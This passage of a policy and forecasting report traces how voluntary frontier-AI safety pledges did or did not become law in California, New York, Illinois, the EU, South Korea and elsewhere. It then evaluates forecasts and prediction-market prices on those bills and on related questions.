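Much of this narrowness came late. The Assembly committee lists changes that legislators made to SB 53 to answer opponents:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
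- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
- They let developers keep risk assessments of models for internal use out of public view, with only confidential summaries going to the state.

Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

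The best evidence that California codified a voluntary practice is the statute itself. In its findings, the legislature wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Legislatures rarely explain so clearly that they are making a voluntary practice mandatory. The required topics, including thresholds, protections, model weights and internal governance, also closely follow what companies promised in Seoul.

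The evidence that the Seoul commitments shaped the rest of the law is weaker. The Assembly committee lists SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group as inspirations for the bill, but not the Seoul commitments. Companies had not promised to protect whistleblowers or report incidents. SB 1047 also came before Seoul, so California might well have legislated without the pledge. The pledge, and the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had published before it, probably influenced the form of the law more than whether one passed.

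The pledges may also have made the law milder. Once developers had frameworks, legislators could require them to publish and follow those frameworks instead of setting safety standards. The governor's veto is a simpler explanation, though, because it had shown legislators what he would not sign.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The bill as passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the Act close to SB 53. Zhang and colleagues describe the two laws as nearly identical, though New York's is stronger in some respects.

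New York can now fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and like California, it defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These reports are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

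New York also planned enforcement in more detail. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator, which opened its registration site on November 10, 2026. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The Act's duties become binding on January 1, 2027.

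*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against the Act for a year, then supported it about a month after Hochul signed it. The article gives no source for the lobbying, but the change would make sense, because by then the Act had lost its ban and most of its fines, and it required little that California didn't already require.

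Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, WGLT, 2026). Dougherty reports that the act follows the California and New York laws, and that Pritzker thinks Congress should pass something similar. The act takes effect in 2027.

Illinois requires developers to have their safety practices audited every year by independent outsiders, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). California had dropped this requirement. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the Illinois law as making companies prove that their systems are safe before release. That seems too strong, since an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without showing that its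 model is safe.

The Illinois law came twelve weeks before the White House accord in which companies promised to hire outside auditors. The largest signatories therefore already knew that one state would require audits, and a researcher who looked only at federal policy would mistake the accord for a new voluntary promise.

In both California and New York, the legislature passed a ban on unsafe releases, but the governor rejected it. The resulting laws mostly require disclosure. The think tank AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Critics would answer that the state still can't stop a dangerous release, even though companies' most important promise was not to make one.

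### The European Union's law and its code

The EU, by contrast, began legislating before companies made their first White House pledges in July 2023. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no separate rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, members of the European Parliament added duties for developers of these models and voted for those duties in June 2023.

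In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to avoid binding duties for developers in the EU AI Act by proposing codes of conduct, without sanctions at first. Negotiators kept the binding duties when they agreed on the text that December. The Seoul commitments, made five months later, could not have caused those duties.

The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting of a code of practice that details these duties. Bengio had said in Seoul that regulation would have to accompany the pledge.

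The influence of voluntary practice is much clearer in the code. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specific criteria for managing risk. Companies had promised this kind of document in Seoul, but the EU left them less freedom to decide what goes in it.

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The code also covers incidents that California's law does not. For example, signatories must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

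| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act |
| May 2025 | Legal deadline for the code of practice |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code, about ten weeks late |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine developers |
| August 2027 | Duties begin for models already on the market before August 2025 |

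For a year, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce with fines. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum fine for one violation.

The Act's main delay concerned its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Those rules don't come from the companies' safety pledges. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, but Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

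### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, seven months after the country hosted the summit. The law took effect on January 22, 2026.

Most of the Act concerns government support for the industry and rules for particular uses of AI, but one part is close to the Seoul commitments, which asked companies to assess risks at every stage. The Act requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. An implementing decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ operations, as in California.

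A parliamentary committee had merged several AI bills in February 2023, before any of the pledges, so the law may not be the quick codification that the sequence suggests. Hosting the summit may have contributed to the law, or the government's interest in regulating AI may have led to both the summit and the law. The overlap in content between the pledges and the law is too general to show which explanation is right.

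The law is also lightly enforced. Its administrative fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose them for at least the first year. If the pledge counts as binding only once a penalty is imposed, it is still not binding after 31 months.

### Countries that have kept to voluntary rules

Canada came close to passing an AI law, for reasons that had little to do with its voluntary code. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. In September 2023 it published a code of conduct for advanced generative AI, which it presented as a temporary measure until the Act passed. Cohere and other companies signed the code. Parliament was still considering the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended the session and all unfinished bills lapsed. The next government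 decided not to revive the Act as a whole. The code has outlasted the bill, and Canada still has no comparable law.

In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the July 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim that month but had not published a bill by the end of 2025, and Parliament has still not passed one. The previous government had shown less interest. Asked by a reporter in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The article also cites a report that three of four developers had not given Britain's AI safety institute the access to unreleased models they had promised. Unlike in the German and Norwegian cases, an apparently broken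 promise was not enough to bring about a law.

Australia published a voluntary AI safety standard in September 2024 and, on the same day, proposed making similar rules mandatory for high-risk uses. In its December 2025 National AI Plan, the government dropped separate mandatory rules, and it now relies on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. This is a case of a voluntary code written by the government, rather than company pledges, failing to become law.

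Japan passed an AI law in May 2025. The law promotes AI research and use and expects companies to cooperate with the government, but it has no penalties, so it doesn't meet this report's definition of a binding rule. A tracker that counts every "AI law" would still list Japan as a country that made its commitments binding. Two years earlier, Japan had led the G7 talks that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and it still prefers guidance.

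This preference for voluntary rules is common. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. They looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct and reporting incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. As of July 30, 2026, none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

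The 22% is the share of existing provisions that bind, not a base rate for how often voluntary commitments become law. Many of the non-binding provisions never began as a company's promise, and the share could rise without any new law if a government withdrew some of its guidance. But the figure shows that governments usually find it much easier to describe good practice than to require it.

Countries may also see less need for their own law if developers follow European rules everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about whether developers will do so. Some argue that they will, because the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself and building a different model for each market would be too expensive. Others argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. The first argument seems stronger for security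 and testing, which a developer does once, and the second for reports and disclosures.

Voluntary commitments can also gain force without a statute. Schwab and colleagues describe a view among practitioners that these commitments develop into shared tests, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. A forecaster asked whether the commitments had become legislation would still have to answer no.

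### Two rates for the AI cases

Looking only at jurisdictions that passed laws would make it seem that pledges always become law. This section instead follows the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, before anyone knew which of them would have a binding law in 2026. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. EU law covers France, Germany and Italy, which leaves eight separate cases.

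The table adds the three US states. "Law" means a statute that puts safety duties on developers of the most capable models and carries penalties. Both lags are measured in calendar months from the pledge or code in the second column, the first to enactment and the second to the date the main duties begin.

| Jurisdiction | Pledge or code | Law | Lag in months | Link from pledge to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
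| California | Seoul, May 2024 | SB 53 | 16 and 20 | Strong for frameworks, weak for other duties |
| New York | Seoul, May 2024 | RAISE Act | 19 and 32 | Indirect, since the final text follows California's |
| Illinois | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Safety Measures Act | 26 and at least 32 | Indirect, through the other two states |
| European Union | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Act | 1 and 15 | None for the Act, strong for its code of practice |
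| South Korea | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Basic Act | 7 and 20 | Weak, since bills came first |
| United States (federal) | White House, July 2023 | None | 41 so far | None |
| Canada | Code of conduct, September 2023 | None | 39 so far | None |
| Japan | G7 code, October 2023 | None with penalties | 38 so far | None |
| Britain | Seoul, May 2024 | None | 31 so far | None |
| Singapore | Seoul, May 2024 | None | 31 so far | None |
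| Australia | Voluntary standard, September 2024 | None | 27 so far | None |

Under a strict definition, a pledge becomes binding only if a national or EU legislature later enacts a duty and there is good evidence that the duty came from what companies had promised. None of the eight cases qualifies, so the rate is 0%. The EU had settled its text before the Seoul summit, and South Korea's bills were older than the pledge.

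Under a loose definition, any law of this kind counts, whether a state or a national legislature passed it and whichever came first. The United States (through its states), the EU and South Korea qualify, so the rate is 3 of 8, or 38%.

The difference depends on whether state laws count and whether evidence of a link is required. Counting state laws but still requiring that evidence gives a rate of 1 of 8, or 13%, because of California. Counting only national and EU laws, with no link required, gives 2 of 8, or 25%. The 25% figure best fits a question about whether a national legislature will pass a frontier safety law, because such questions rarely depend on why the legislature passed it.

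Other ways of counting give higher figures that are harder to defend. Five of the eleven rows in the table (45%) have a law, but the table includes the three states only because they passed laws, and they are just 3 of 50 states (6%). Counting France, Germany and Italy separately would raise the loose rate to 6 of 11 (55%), but their laws on this subject came from a single EU decision.

All the rates cover only about two and a half years from the Seoul summit, and every case without a law is censored, since a law could still pass. The eight cases also aren't independent. Legislators in New York and Illinois borrowed from California, whose bill drew on the EU Act, and a federal law that overrode the state laws could turn three entries in the table into one.

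## How forecasts of AI laws turned out

Forecasters put probabilities on several of these laws before the outcomes were known. Some used sites such as Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which combine many people's estimates into one crowd forecast. Others traded on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so people usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

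The value of a forecast depends heavily on when people made it. In the last weeks of a year, almost anyone following the news would give a bill that has passed neither chamber a 1% chance of becoming law by year-end, so that forecast shows little skill. A forecast made six months earlier is better evidence of skill.

### Two questions about Congress

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* and Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* (2024) were forecasting questions on whether a federal AI law would pass before January 1, 2026. The final crowd forecast on each was 1%, and Congress passed no qualifying law.

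RAND's crowd forecast was about 4% on May 1, 2025, judging by the later change recorded in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025). It had fallen to 1% by June 6, almost seven months before the deadline, according to a second RAND Forecasting Initiative record. Metaculus was still at 5% in mid-August, according to its *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). In July, Manifold traders gave 15% to a similar question, whether the US would regulate AI development by the end of the year, according to a list of related markets beside Manifold's *Will the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*.

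RAND's crowd forecast 4% and had a Brier score of 0.0016, better than the 0.0225 for Manifold's 15%. But someone who knew only that about 2% of bills in Congress become law, and so forecast 2%, would have scored 0.0004. Because most bills fail, a low score on a failed bill is weak evidence of insight.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of these differences. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images, had passed both chambers by May 1, 2025, and became law later that month. RAND's criteria required a law to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as prohibited uses of the technology. Someone reading only those criteria could easily have counted the Act. But according to the question's introduction, the Act did not count because it deals with publishing AI-generated content and doesn't directly regulate AI systems or their development. If it had counted, RAND's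 4% forecast would have scored 0.92, almost the worst possible result.

RAND also excluded executive orders, agency rules under existing laws, research funding, and general privacy or cybersecurity laws. A forecaster who correctly expected the government to act on AI could therefore still have answered the question incorrectly.

Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) was about the moratorium on state AI rules. It opened on June 6, two weeks after the House passed the measure. A moratorium of any length counted, as did one that applied only to states taking federal money. But it had to be in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that opponents cannot filibuster. These bills can include little that is unrelated to the budget, and lawyers disagreed about whether the moratorium was allowed.

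After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, the crowd's forecast settled at 3% and stayed there for at least a month. It covered only the chance that senators would revive the moratorium in another reconciliation bill that year, which they did not do. As with the federal law, the late forecast mostly reflected what had already happened.

### Bills on a governor's desk

Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) also ended at 1%. The question opened on August 6 and closed on September 30, the day after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the final forecast is not evidence of foresight.

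While the bill was still on Newsom's desk, forecasters disagreed about whether he would veto it. The opening post of the online discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* pointed out that California governors veto only about 15% of bills, while a Manifold market put the chance of a veto near 50%. Other participants thought the market's estimate was too low. One gave 80%, arguing that Newsom would not want to anger large technology companies or Nancy Pelosi, who had publicly opposed the bill. Another guessed 60% and noted that seven Democrats had voted no and many had not voted, which is unusual for a bill that reaches the governor.

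Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* later showed a 77% chance of a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for the bill becoming law without one. Newsom vetoed it. As forecasts of whether the bill would become law, the 15% veto rate gets a Brier score of 0.72, the 50% price 0.25 and the later 77% veto forecast 0.05.

The 15% rate came from the wrong reference class, because most bills that reach a governor have little organized opposition and SB 1047 had a great deal. A class of AI bills would have been just as misleading, because Newsom signed 18 of them that year and vetoed the most prominent one, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Forecasters could infer little from the legislature's support about what one person with different political interests would do. Even the threat of a veto can stop a bill, as MultiState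 reports happened to a comprehensive AI bill in Connecticut the same year.

Market prices can also reflect motives other than belief. The participant who guessed 60% described their bet on a veto as largely "an emotional hedge" that would pay off if the veto they feared happened. They would otherwise have bet much less. A few traders like this can move the price in a small play-money market.

New York's RAISE Act also depended on the governor's signature, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026). Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) opened on November 28, when the legislature had passed the bill but not yet sent it to Hochul. The crowd's forecast once jumped from about 31% to 59% in a single day. On December 8, two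 Manifold markets stood at 80%, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*.

The markets' 80% was a good forecast of the signature, but it didn't cover what the law would contain. Governors of New York can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it. The same post gives two conflicting estimates of how often Hochul had done this, one bill in seven and one in three. With an 80% chance of a signature, the chance of a law without such amendments was about 69% at the lower rate and 53% at the higher one. Many of these amendments are minor, though, and the post doesn't establish how often they were substantial, because finding out would have taken about a week of work.

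The changes to New York's RAISE Act were substantial, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They made it hard to resolve the Manifold prediction market *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*. The market's creator had promised that a weakened Act would still count as having become law, but a near-copy of California's law would not. After asking traders for advice and selling their own position, the creator gave the original text, the final text and the criteria to two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT. Both judged that it was still the same bill, and the market resolved yes on January 9.

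Three weeks after Hochul signed the law, the market's last price was only 90% because traders still doubted whether the law met the market's criteria. The market did not cover whether New York would ban unsafe releases. That needed a separate question, and New York did not ban them.

### The EU's law and its deadlines

Forecasters found it easier to predict what the EU would enact than when. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (Beck, Aldred and Morrison, 2023) opened on Metaculus in October 2023, a month before France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct. (Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses.) The crowd's final forecast was 99%, and the question resolved yes on July 12, 2024. That final forecast was easy to make because negotiators had settled the point in December 2023.

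Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) opened on December 22, 2023, soon after that agreement. The question would resolve yes only if the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal before May 25, 2024. EU governments gave their final approval on May 21, but officials still had to sign and publish the text, which took until July 12. The law missed the deadline by seven weeks even though no major institution still opposed it.

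The crowd finished at 16%, but judging by its scores, it seems to have been far more confident earlier. Good Judgment Open ranks forecasters by how much better their average Brier score was than the typical participant's, and the leader was ahead by 0.98. Scores on the site run from 0 (perfect) to 2, so the typical participant must have averaged at least 0.98, which is the score for giving 70% to something that doesn't happen (2 × 0.7²). The typical participant was probably at 70% or higher for much of those five months.

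The crowd was also small, with 40 people compared with an average of 156 on the site's older questions. But its mistake is common. The Act was almost certain to pass, and people who are confident that a law will pass can easily become too confident about the date. If an Act needs four more steps and each has an independent 85% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four do is only 52%.

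A question that asks for a date avoids this sharp cutoff. Schoenegger (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* The crowd's estimate of May 30, 2024, was nine days after the actual date, May 21. The question opened in December 2021, but this was most likely the crowd's last estimate, made when the remaining schedule was largely public.

### Does nothing ever happen?

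| Question | Opened | Earlier forecast | Last recorded forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | By May 2025 | 4% (May 2025) | 1% | No |
| Federal AI law before 2026 (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 5% (August 2025) | 1% | No |
| Senate passes a moratorium in 2025 (Good Judgment Open) | June 2025 | – | 3% | No |
| SB 1047 becomes law (Metaculus) | August 2024 | About 50%, then 23%, on Manifold | 1%, after the veto | No |
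| RAISE Act becomes law by February 7, 2026 (Good Judgment Open) | November 2025 | 31% | 59% | Yes |
| RAISE Act is law on January 1, 2026 (Manifold) | By July 2025 | 80% (December 8) | 90% | Yes |
| EU publishes AI Act before May 25, 2024 (Good Judgment Open) | December 2023 | Probably 70% or more | 16% | No |
| AI Act covers foundation models (Beck and colleagues) | October 2023 | – | 99% | Yes |
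| Date the EU passes the AI Act (Schoenegger) | December 2021 | – | May 30, 2024 | May 21, 2024 |

Forecasters have a saying that "nothing ever happens", meaning that people overestimate the chance of dramatic change and should usually bet on no. Five of the eight yes-or-no questions in the table resolved no, which gives the saying some support. But two of those five questions were about the same event, as were two of the three that resolved yes.

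Counting each event once leaves four that did not happen and two that did. California's SB 53 is a third that did. In July 2025, Manifold traders gave a 47% chance that California would pass an AI safety bill that year, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. They gave New York a 63% chance, and in December it enacted the RAISE Act, which is already in the count.

A forecaster who believed the saying and gave 5% to all seven events would have had a Brier score of 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each event 50%. The saying worked well for the two events in Congress, neither of which happened, but badly for the other five, since three of them did. Giving 5% to the events in Congress and 50% to the rest would have scored 0.18. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but forecasters could have seen the reasons for it beforehand. A federal law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, whereas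 the RAISE Act needed only a signature when Good Judgment Open's question opened.

States do not pass most of their AI bills either. Of the 694 AI bills that MultiState was tracking in 45 states in 2024, 90 (13%) had become law. "Yes" is a common outcome only for forecasting questions about whether a large and interested state will pass some AI law, or about a bill near the end of the legislative process. People also tend to write questions about events that seem uncertain and important, so the three in seven that resolved "yes" are not a base rate for AI laws in general.

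Even for Congress, the saying should be applied with care. Congress passed an AI law in 2025, although it did not count toward the forecast. The moratorium's defeat was a "no" outcome, but it allowed more to happen because it left the states free to legislate.

### Predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reports that 33 of the 69 predictions graded since 2018 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half.

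Seven of the graded predictions are labeled as policy. Three were hits, three were partial and one was a miss:

| Made in | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An elected British, American or EU politician backs regulating advanced AI labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
| 2023 | Global governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2023 | US or British competition authorities investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
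| 2023 | Authorities investigate an AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial |
| 2024 | Leading labs change how they collect data as court cases near trial | Hit |
| 2024 | The EU applies the AI Act more softly than expected at first | Partial |
| 2025 | Trump orders a ban on state AI laws and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial |

The 2023 prediction about voluntary commitments bears most directly on whether pledges become law. The graders judged it correct because what companies and governments had promised at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits was still voluntary a year later. The EU had enacted the AI Act in the meantime, but the prediction was about global governance, which arguably doesn't include a European law. A broader prediction that AI rules would stay voluntary would have been wrong within nine months.

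The grades are also more lenient than a forecasting site would allow. Trump's order of December 2025 did not ban state laws outright, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it, as a separate State of AI Report essay acknowledges. A yes-or-no question that required both the ban and the ruling would have resolved no. The election prediction got a partial grade with the comment "Not yet". None of the predictions has a probability, so readers can't measure calibration, and a correct prediction of something 90% likely counts the same as a correct prediction of something unlikely.

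One of the report's open predictions is that a US state will pass a law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents. It will be graded in 2027.

Expert surveys do not fill the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that repeatedly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in past forecasting tournaments) about the future of AI. The main topics of its eighth round, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), were AI's effect on society, the arrival of human-level AI and progress on a benchmark, not laws. A panel that asked the same people about the same bill every few months would preserve the early forecasts that are hardest to recover.

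### A crypto bill for comparison

The CLARITY Act would have given the US its first general rules for cryptocurrency markets. It is a useful comparison for AI bills because it also concerned a fast-growing technology and had the president's support. Far more people bet on it than on AI bills, so its prediction-market prices are easier to follow.

On July 1, 2026, Polymarket traders gave the CLARITY Act a 48% chance. The investment bank Jefferies was warning that the Senate had only 20 working days left before its recess (Mathew, 2026, *CLARITY Act Senate Passage at Risk, Jefferies Warns*). The Senate did not vote until September 15. By that morning, the price for enactment in 2026 had fallen to 19% (Francis, 2026, *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder*).

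Traders also gave the bill a 53% chance of winning a Senate majority. If it could not become law without one, the 19% chance they gave to enactment implies a 36% chance of enactment after a majority vote (0.19 ÷ 0.53). Traders evidently understood that a majority would not be enough, because the bill needed 60 votes.

The Clarity Act, a crypto bill, got 49 votes in the Senate, 11 short of the 60 it needed, with 50 against. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) attributes the defeat to Democrats and a handful of Republicans. Republicans hold 53 seats, so at least four of them did not vote for the bill, even though President Trump backed it (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). By October 10, the odds of passage on Polymarket had fallen to 5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket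 puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026) notes that the bill remained on the Senate calendar after the vote, though Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its main authors, declared, "It's over." Unless Congress acts, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, like the AI bills. The 48% forecast would then have a Brier score of 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

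These odds fell because time was running out and there weren't enough votes, and both problems were visible in July. Frontier AI bills face the same 60-vote requirement, and the president has shown less enthusiasm for them.

### How well political markets are calibrated

A handful of bills can't show whether events priced at 48% generally happen about 48% of the time. Le (2026) examined this question in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, using 353 million trades on 429,000 yes-or-no contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. About 6,600 of the Kalshi contracts and 14,400 of the Polymarket contracts were political.

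Le compared prices with outcomes by fitting the equation

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price

where the log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If prices are perfectly calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so likely events happen more often than the price suggests and unlikely ones less often. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. Le estimated b separately for six subjects, nine lengths of time before the contract closed and four sizes of trade.

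Kalshi's political prices were too close to 50%, with a slope of 1.83 between one week and one month before closing and 1.73 at more than a month. Based on the slope alone, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before closing corresponds to a chance of about 83%. The average gap between price and outcome was 11.7 percentage points in politics and at most 2.2 points in any other subject. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45.

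Political prices were poorly calibrated but still useful. Their Brier score of 0.119 was the best of the six subjects. The prices distinguished very well between events that happened and events that did not, but understated the difference in their likelihood.

On Kalshi, large political trades were less well calibrated than small ones. The calibration slope, where 1 is perfect, was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. This is surprising because large bets are often assumed to come from well-informed traders. The pattern was not reliable on Polymarket, and Le does not claim to explain these results. About half of the raw variation in the slopes was probably noise, but political prices were too close to 50% in every check.

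These results partly support the saying that "nothing ever happens." If prices are too close to 50%, a 28% chance of a law is too high. Correcting it with a slope of 1.73 and no other adjustment gives 16%. But an 80% chance is too low, so the saying doesn't hold for bills that are already likely to pass.

Applying this correction to AI bills is still risky. Le's political category combines elections with government policy, and the slopes vary within it. Contracts about the Trump administration, which are probably the closest to AI policy, had slopes from 0.54 to 1.64, so some of those prices were too extreme. Le also left out prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents, which excludes the many AI forecasts that ended at 1% or 3%. The study covers markets, not crowd forecasts like those of RAND or Good Judgment Open.

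The AI record is too small to show whether forecasts of AI laws are too cautious. The RAISE Act passed after trading at 63% and 80%, which is consistent with prices being too cautious, but the EU missed a deadline that forecasters had probably expected it to meet. A researcher would need about 80 independent questions to tell whether events given a 70% chance happen between 60% and 80% of the time. There are seven events here, from four legislatures, and two of them concern the same European law.

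Forecasts on similar questions sometimes disagree. In November 2025, a list beside Schoenegger's question showed a 1% chance of a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 and a 10% chance of federal legislation requiring cybersecurity around AI models by then. A law requiring cybersecurity around AI models would normally also count as AI regulation, so its chance should not have been ten times as high. The most likely explanation is that few people had gone back to update the less popular question. Forecasters can often find inconsistencies like this more easily than errors in a single forecast.

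### Questions still open in December 2026

| Question | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety bill becomes law by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | 28% | Mid-May 2026 |
| AI regulation becomes law by January 1, 2027 (Kalshi) | 17% | June 3, 2026 |
| New AI safety requirement by statute or executive order in 2026 (Metaculus) | 21% | July 2026 |
| Mandatory federal safety checks before January 20, 2029 (Metaculus) | 35%, then 25% | August, then October 2025 |
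| New US law regulates powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed before 2028 (Metaculus) | 70%, then 72% | August, then October 2025 |

The first three questions look similar but count different things. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* counts a law that imposes restrictions such as forbidding the release of certain models or limiting how developers train them. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* also counts an executive order. Its criteria, quoted by Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, include incident reporting and risk assessments. A requirement must apply because of a model's general capability, and rules on federal purchasing don't count. A law that only made developers report incidents would therefore count on Metaculus but might not on Polymarket.

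A White House decision had a large effect on the Metaculus question. In May 2026, after reports that officials were studying an order to vet new models before release, an automated trader on Manifold raised its estimate from 12% to 45%. Mandatory vetting would have counted toward a yes. The June order made the reviews voluntary, and Metaculus forecasters cited the "watered down" order as one reason for a lower probability. As with SB 1047, the outcome depended more on what one official was willing to sign than on general interest in regulation.

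The number of people behind each forecast also varies. Metaculus had 820 forecasters on its question, while ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* recorded only $31 of trading on Kalshi's contract in 24 hours, so one person could have moved the contract's 17% price with very little money.

None of the three had clearly happened by December 5. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was neither a statute nor an executive order, and neither chamber had passed a frontier safety bill. With less than four weeks left, all three will probably resolve no unless Congress attaches a measure to a year-end bill, so the summer prices are now far too high.

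The prices on the two longer-term questions date from 2025, before the government forced two models off the market, the bills of 2026 and the midterm elections. They are also hard to reconcile. Forecasters thought stricter law for open-source models was almost three times as likely as mandatory safety checks by any federal instrument, even though the law had a year less to pass.

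## From a base rate to a probability for a given date

Suppose that on December 6, 2026, a forecaster is estimating how likely Congress is to enact binding safety duties for frontier developers before January 1, 2028. The forecaster can base a first estimate on the yearly rate at which laws followed past pledges, or on the chances that a bill clears each remaining step. The forecaster then has to adjust for things neither method captures well, such as a possible presidential veto.

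### Resolution criteria

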